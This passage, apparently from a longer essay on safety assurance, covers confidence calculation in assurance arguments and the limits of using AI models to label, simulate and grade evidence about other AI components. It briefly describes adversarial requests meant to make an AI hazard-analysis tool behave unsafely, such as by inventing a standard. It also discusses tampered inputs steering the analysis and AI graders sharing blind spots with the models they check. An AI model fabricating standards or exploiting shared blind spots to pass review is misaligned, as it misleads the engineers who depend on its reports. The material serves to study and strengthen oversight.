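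A team could also improve its count by adding doubts that are easy to answer. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) warn in *Defeater Cards* that poor documentation makes such gaming possible. They drew on 46 papers to derive 16 criteria for recording a defeater, including who raised it, which version of the system it concerned, why the team dismissed it, what risk remains and what should reopen the question. A card for the doubt "a visitor may enter the hall" could give the lock as the answer and a propped-open door as the reason to reopen the question. The researchers applied the cards to two systems but have not yet tested whether the cards help reviewers find more faults.

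A more basic weakness is that someone has to decide which doubts are credible. People who already believe an aircraft is safe will find few credible doubts. Counter-cases and outside reviewers help, but finding doubts still depends on what people know and how much they want to find them.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) points out that doubts small enough to dismiss one at a time can add up. If a case rests on 50 independent claims and engineers are 99% confident in each, the probability that all 50 are true is only about 61%. This is one reason some researchers want to calculate confidence.

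### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

A single probability can hide how much evidence lies behind it. Someone who knows nothing about a detector and someone who has seen it fail in half of 1,000 trials might both put the chance of success at 50%. Subjective logic keeps the two apart by dividing an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, calculate them from r favourable and s unfavourable observations:

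- belief = r ÷ (r + s + 2)
- disbelief = s ÷ (r + s + 2)
- uncertainty = 2 ÷ (r + s + 2)

The 2 is a conventional weight for starting out with no evidence. With no observations, the opinion is all uncertainty. Eighteen successes and no failures give a belief of 0.90 and an uncertainty of 0.10. With 180 successes and 20 failures, belief is almost the same, at 0.89, but most of the rest is disbelief. More trials would reduce the uncertainty in the first case, whereas in the second the engineers already know that the detector fails about one time in ten.

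Herd and colleagues attach such opinions to the goals, evidence and assumptions of a GSN diagram. They also give each link two opinions, one for how strongly the conclusion follows if the premise is true and one for how strongly it follows if the premise is false. If a goal needs all its subgoals, the calculation resembles multiplying probabilities. If any one subgoal is enough, it resembles calculating the probability that at least one of them holds.

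In their example, three pieces of evidence support a small argument. Even when the engineers believe all the evidence completely, belief in the top goal is only 0.86, because each link adds a little uncertainty. With less than perfect evidence, belief falls to 0.74, with 0.05 disbelief and 0.21 uncertainty. One goal has no evidence, but because it only reinforces another goal, the result is the same as if the argument had left it out.

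### Two pieces of evidence, one source

Suppose the claim is that the detector will report the next worker who kneels beside the conveyor. The engineers have 18 recordings of kneeling workers, and the detector's output matches the label in all of them. The detector also reports the worker in each of 18 simulated approaches. Each set of evidence alone gives a belief of 0.90 and an uncertainty of 0.10.

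If the two are independent, the engineers can use cumulative fusion, which adds the observations:

belief = 36 ÷ 38 ≈ 0.95, uncertainty = 2 ÷ 38 ≈ 0.05

Now suppose the same AI model labelled the recordings and drew the simulated workers. For dependent evidence, Herd and colleagues recommend averaging fusion, which in effect takes the mean of the observations:

belief = 18 ÷ 20 = 0.90, uncertainty = 2 ÷ 20 = 0.10

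The simulation has added nothing, and treating it as independent would have halved the uncertainty without justification.

Averaging can also make favourable evidence lower the engineers' confidence. If there were only 8 simulated approaches, all successful, the mean would be 13 observations and belief would fall to 0.87, below the 0.90 from the recordings alone. If the simulation repeats what the recordings already show, belief should stay at 0.90.

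A better approach is to represent the shared source directly. Suppose the engineers are 80% confident that the AI model can recognise kneeling people. In subjective logic, they can discount evidence by their trust in its source, here by multiplying belief by 0.8 and adding the remainder to uncertainty. Because the pieces of evidence share a source, the engineers should combine them first and discount the result once, instead of discounting each piece before combining them, as they would with separate sources.

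| Sets of 18 successful trials | Belief if each set has its own source | Belief if all share one source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.79 |

With a shared source, belief cannot exceed 0.80, however many trials the engineers run. To raise it above that, they need evidence about the source itself or evidence that does not depend on it. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that shared data sets and AI models often violate the independence assumption, and leave a systematic treatment to later work.

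### Updating confidence in operation

*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) extends the calculation to a system in service. It uses safety performance indicators, which are measurements that engineers attach to a claim, each with a threshold. A measurement that crosses its threshold counts as evidence against the claim.

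The example is a network that detects traffic cones in the CARLA driving simulator. In testing, it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956. While the simulated car drives, a monitor checks ten frames at a time. A frame counts against the claim if the network misses at least half of the nearby cones. The method adds the ten results to the earlier evidence, then penalizes violations by moving some of the belief directly to disbelief.

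Suppose three of the ten frames are violations. With more than 2,400 earlier observations, an ordinary statistical update would barely change the belief, leaving it at about 0.955. If the penalty takes away a quarter of the belief, the value drops immediately to 0.72 and recovers only slowly. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues chose this behaviour because they want safety managers to react promptly. The resulting value is useful as an alarm, but it is no longer an estimate of how probable the claim is.

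The monitor could also increase confidence without good reason, because it counts a frame with no cones as a success. With nobody in the hall, a similar monitor in the robot cell, running at 50 frames a second, would count 180,000 successes in an hour, and belief would rise from 0.956 to 0.999. A network that missed 40% of the cones in every frame would also increase belief, because it would never reach the threshold for a failure.

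Herd, Heinemann and colleagues assume that successive groups of frames are independent, although the same hidden cone may affect many of them. Their monitor can count misses only because the simulator records where every cone is, and a factory has no such record.

### The objection to calculated confidence

Graydon and Holloway studied methods for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* reports their conclusion that these methods "require further validation" before anyone should recommend them for deciding whether to put a critical system into service.

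The cone example shows why validation matters. Its belief of 0.956 is essentially the share of cones that the network found, which is different from confidence that the network is good enough. Missing 106 of 2,440 cones strongly supports a safety claim that allows the network to miss 7%, but refutes one that allows only 1%. The formula gives 0.956 in both cases because it does not include the allowed miss rate, so a reader who saw only that number could not tell whether the claim was supported.

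Bloomfield and Rushby expect the criticism not to apply to Assurance 2.0. Their method puts sound argument first, so a high number should not be able to compensate for a missing premise. They also hold that no single measurement can capture confidence, according to *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024). This is a reasonable defence of the method's design, but it does not show that the numbers are accurate.

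Herd and colleagues give a more practical reply, that a calculation forces engineers to state how far they trust each link. It also shows which weak link affects the conclusion most. Engineers can use it to compare the links without believing the final figure, but they may still not find it worth the effort. In a recent study that Herd and colleagues cite, practitioners were mainly concerned about the extra work and the lack of guidance.

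Researchers could test a method for calculating confidence by applying it to many modest claims before the answers are available. If about 90 of 100 claims given 90% confidence later prove true in field data, the method is well calibrated for claims of that kind. This test would not work for claims about extremely rare failures, because nobody would learn the answers in time.

### When AI supplies the evidence about AI

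Assurance of AI and AI for assurance overlap when an AI model produces evidence about a learned component. The model may label test images, build a simulator or grade results. Its mistakes matter most where they coincide with the component's.

When an AI model labels the test data, its mistakes can hide a detector's mistakes. Suppose 1,000 test frames each show a kneeling worker, and the detector misses 50 of them, or 5%. The AI model that labelled the frames also missed the worker in 50. If the two models' mistakes are unrelated, both will miss the worker in only two or three frames, and the measured miss rate will stay at about 5%. But both models may have been trained on images with few kneeling people. If they miss the worker in 40 of the same frames, the test counts the detector's "nobody" as correct in all 40, and the measured miss rate falls to 10 in 950 labelled people, or 1.1%.

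The labels are 95% accurate for these frames in both cases, so label accuracy alone does not reveal the problem. Neither would checking the frames on which the models disagree, because they agree on these 40. The engineers need to check a random sample of frames that both models classify as empty. If 40 of 20,000 such frames contain a person, a sample of about 1,500 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. At five seconds a frame, this takes one person about two hours.

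If a simulator uses an AI model trained on few images of kneeling people, it may draw them badly, or draw only the kinds that the detector already recognizes. Comparing only the overall results of simulated and real tests can hide this. Suppose the detector finds 99% of simulated kneeling workers and only 80% of real ones, but performs equally well in both settings for everyone else. If 3% of the people in the tests are kneeling, the overall detection rates differ by less than 0.6 percentage points. Engineers should therefore compare simulated and real results separately for each posture.

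Suppose a language model grades hazard analyses and passes 95% of those that have no serious omission and 40% of those that have one. A good analysis is then 2.4 times as likely to pass as a defective one. An engineer who gave an analysis a 50% chance of being good should raise that to 70% if it passes. But if another copy of the same model wrote the analysis, the grader may miss the same omissions. If it passes 90% of the defective analyses, a pass should raise the engineer's estimate only from 50% to 51%.

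A grader from another company may do better, but its errors won't necessarily be independent of the writer's, since both models may have learned from much of the same public text. In the experiments on redundant networks, training on separate images reduced the correlation between the networks' errors, but it remained above one half. The engineers can measure the overlap by planting omissions in finished analyses and recording which ones the writer and the grader each miss.

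### An AI tool that analyses itself

Using a second AI model to check the first raises the question of who checks the second. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (July 2026), Samuel Tetteh and colleagues address this question by having an AI hazard-analysis tool apply STPA to itself.

In the tool, a language model describes the losses, hazards and control structure of a system. A conventional program then creates a blank entry for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe action. The model must fill in each entry or explain why it does not apply. The tool runs eight automatic checks for problems such as vague wording or doubtful references to standards. It withholds the PDF report until the report passes or an engineer gives a written reason to override the checks.

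This prevents the model from skipping an entry unnoticed. But a control action missing from the description gets no entries. In one analysis, the model filled all 156 entries with unsafe actions and marked none as inapplicable, so a full table is not evidence of careful judgement.

For the self-analysis, Tetteh and colleagues treated the language model, the automatic checks and the engineer as controllers. They identified hazards such as an unrecorded change of model, a report that goes out with unresolved errors, and a tampered system description that steers the analysis. From these hazards, they derived eight governance principles, covering matters including logging and recording the exact model version. Another 21 principles set out how the model should do the analysis.

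The team then tested whether models would arrive at the same principles. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together produced 18 of the 21 analysis principles and all eight governance principles. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini together produced 12 analysis principles and three governance principles. For a second AI tool, which reviews code, the Claude pair again produced all eight governance principles.

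These results are weaker than they seem because the models had all 29 principles in their instructions. The team gives some evidence that the models were not merely repeating them. Under the same instructions, analyses of a car's emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's landing system produced none of the governance principles in the main comparison. When GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini received no principles, they still produced an average of 4.7 of the eight over three runs. So an AI model can identify some of these hazards unaided, but the perfect scores don't show that it would find all of them without help.

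The scoring was also crude. A program searched the analyses for keywords, and longer system descriptions tended to produce more matches. When GPT-4o judged the same material, it agreed only moderately with the program (kappa 0.39). For the analysis written without any principles, GPT-4o found all 21 analysis principles and the program found 13. No safety engineers have scored these analyses, so nobody knows which scorer was more accurate.

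The clearest benefit came from the 21 analysis principles. The team wrote 20 requests designed to make the tool behave unsafely, such as by inventing a standard. With the principles, the average safety score rose from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2, and the share of requests handled fully safely rose from 10% to 80%. General instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest made no measurable difference. However, the team's own views of safe behaviour shaped both the principles and the scoring, and the test did not measure whether the tool found more real hazards.

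Tetteh and colleagues suggest that self-analysis eventually reaches a stable point. Let C be the tool's current principles and Φ(C) the governance principles that its self-analysis produces. Each round adds the new ones:

next C = C ∪ Φ(C)

The process stops when everything in Φ(C) is already in C. The paper defines Φ(C) as a selection from the eight known principles, so the process must stop once C includes all eight, whatever the analysis finds. If the tool discovered a ninth hazard, such as engineers no longer reading 200-page reports, the measure could not register it. Tetteh and colleagues acknowledge that a finer measure might reveal further hazards and that they have not proved convergence.

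Self-analysis therefore doesn't end the regress, but it can reduce the remaining task, because engineers can check a log or a model version without trusting the model.

### What could end the regress

Adding more AI reviewers helps only with errors that at least one of them can recognise. Suppose a draft contains ten errors, one of which no reviewer can recognise, and each reviewer removes 80% of the other errors still present. One review leaves 2.8 errors on average and three leave 1.07. Even a hundred reviews would leave the error that no reviewer can recognise, so engineers need a check that shares none of the AI reviewers' reasons for failing.

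When a claim is mathematical, engineers can use a trusted proof checker, whose result does not depend on who or what wrote the proof. The checker can have a bug, but it can be small enough for people to inspect, and engineers can run a second checker written by someone else. A checker still cannot establish that the property being proved is the right one.

Physical measurement tests a claim against the world rather than against another model's description of it. If a dummy kneels beside the conveyor and the arm does not slow down, the claim that it will slow down is false, however many models approved the detector. Instruments also need checking, but this is manageable because engineers can compare a tape measure with a more accurate reference whose errors are unrelated to those of neural networks. A measurement covers only the postures, clothing and lighting that somebody chose to test,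 and if an AI model chose them, the test plan may miss the same cases the model overlooks.

Assurance relies mainly on independent human judgement where no proof or measurement exists, as with the claim that the hazard analysis is complete. A worker may know of undocumented habits on the factory floor. But people's judgement is independent only if they form it before seeing the AI's output, and people can share blind spots too. Those who worked on the Nimrod's safety case shared the assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway. For the robot cell, it would help to include a maintenance worker and an engineer from another company, neither of whom has a stake in the answer.

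Some doubt will remain about whether the hazard list is complete. Under Assurance 2.0, the assurance case should record this as a residual doubt, along with who accepted it and which events would reopen it, such as a new gripper or a part found on the wrong side of the hall.
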